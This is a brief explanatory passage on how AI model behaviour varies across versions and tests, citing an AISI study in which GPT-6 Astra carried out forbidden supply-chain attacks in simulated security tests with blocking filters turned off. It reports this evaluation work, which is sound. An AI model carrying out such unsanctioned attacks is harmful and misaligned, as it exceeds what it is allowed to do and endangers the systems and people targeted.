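A newer model from the same developer can also behave worse than an older one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks in simulated security tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table. The two tests differ too much to show that OpenAI fixed the problem between versions, but they show how much a model's apparent tendency to cheat can depend on the test.
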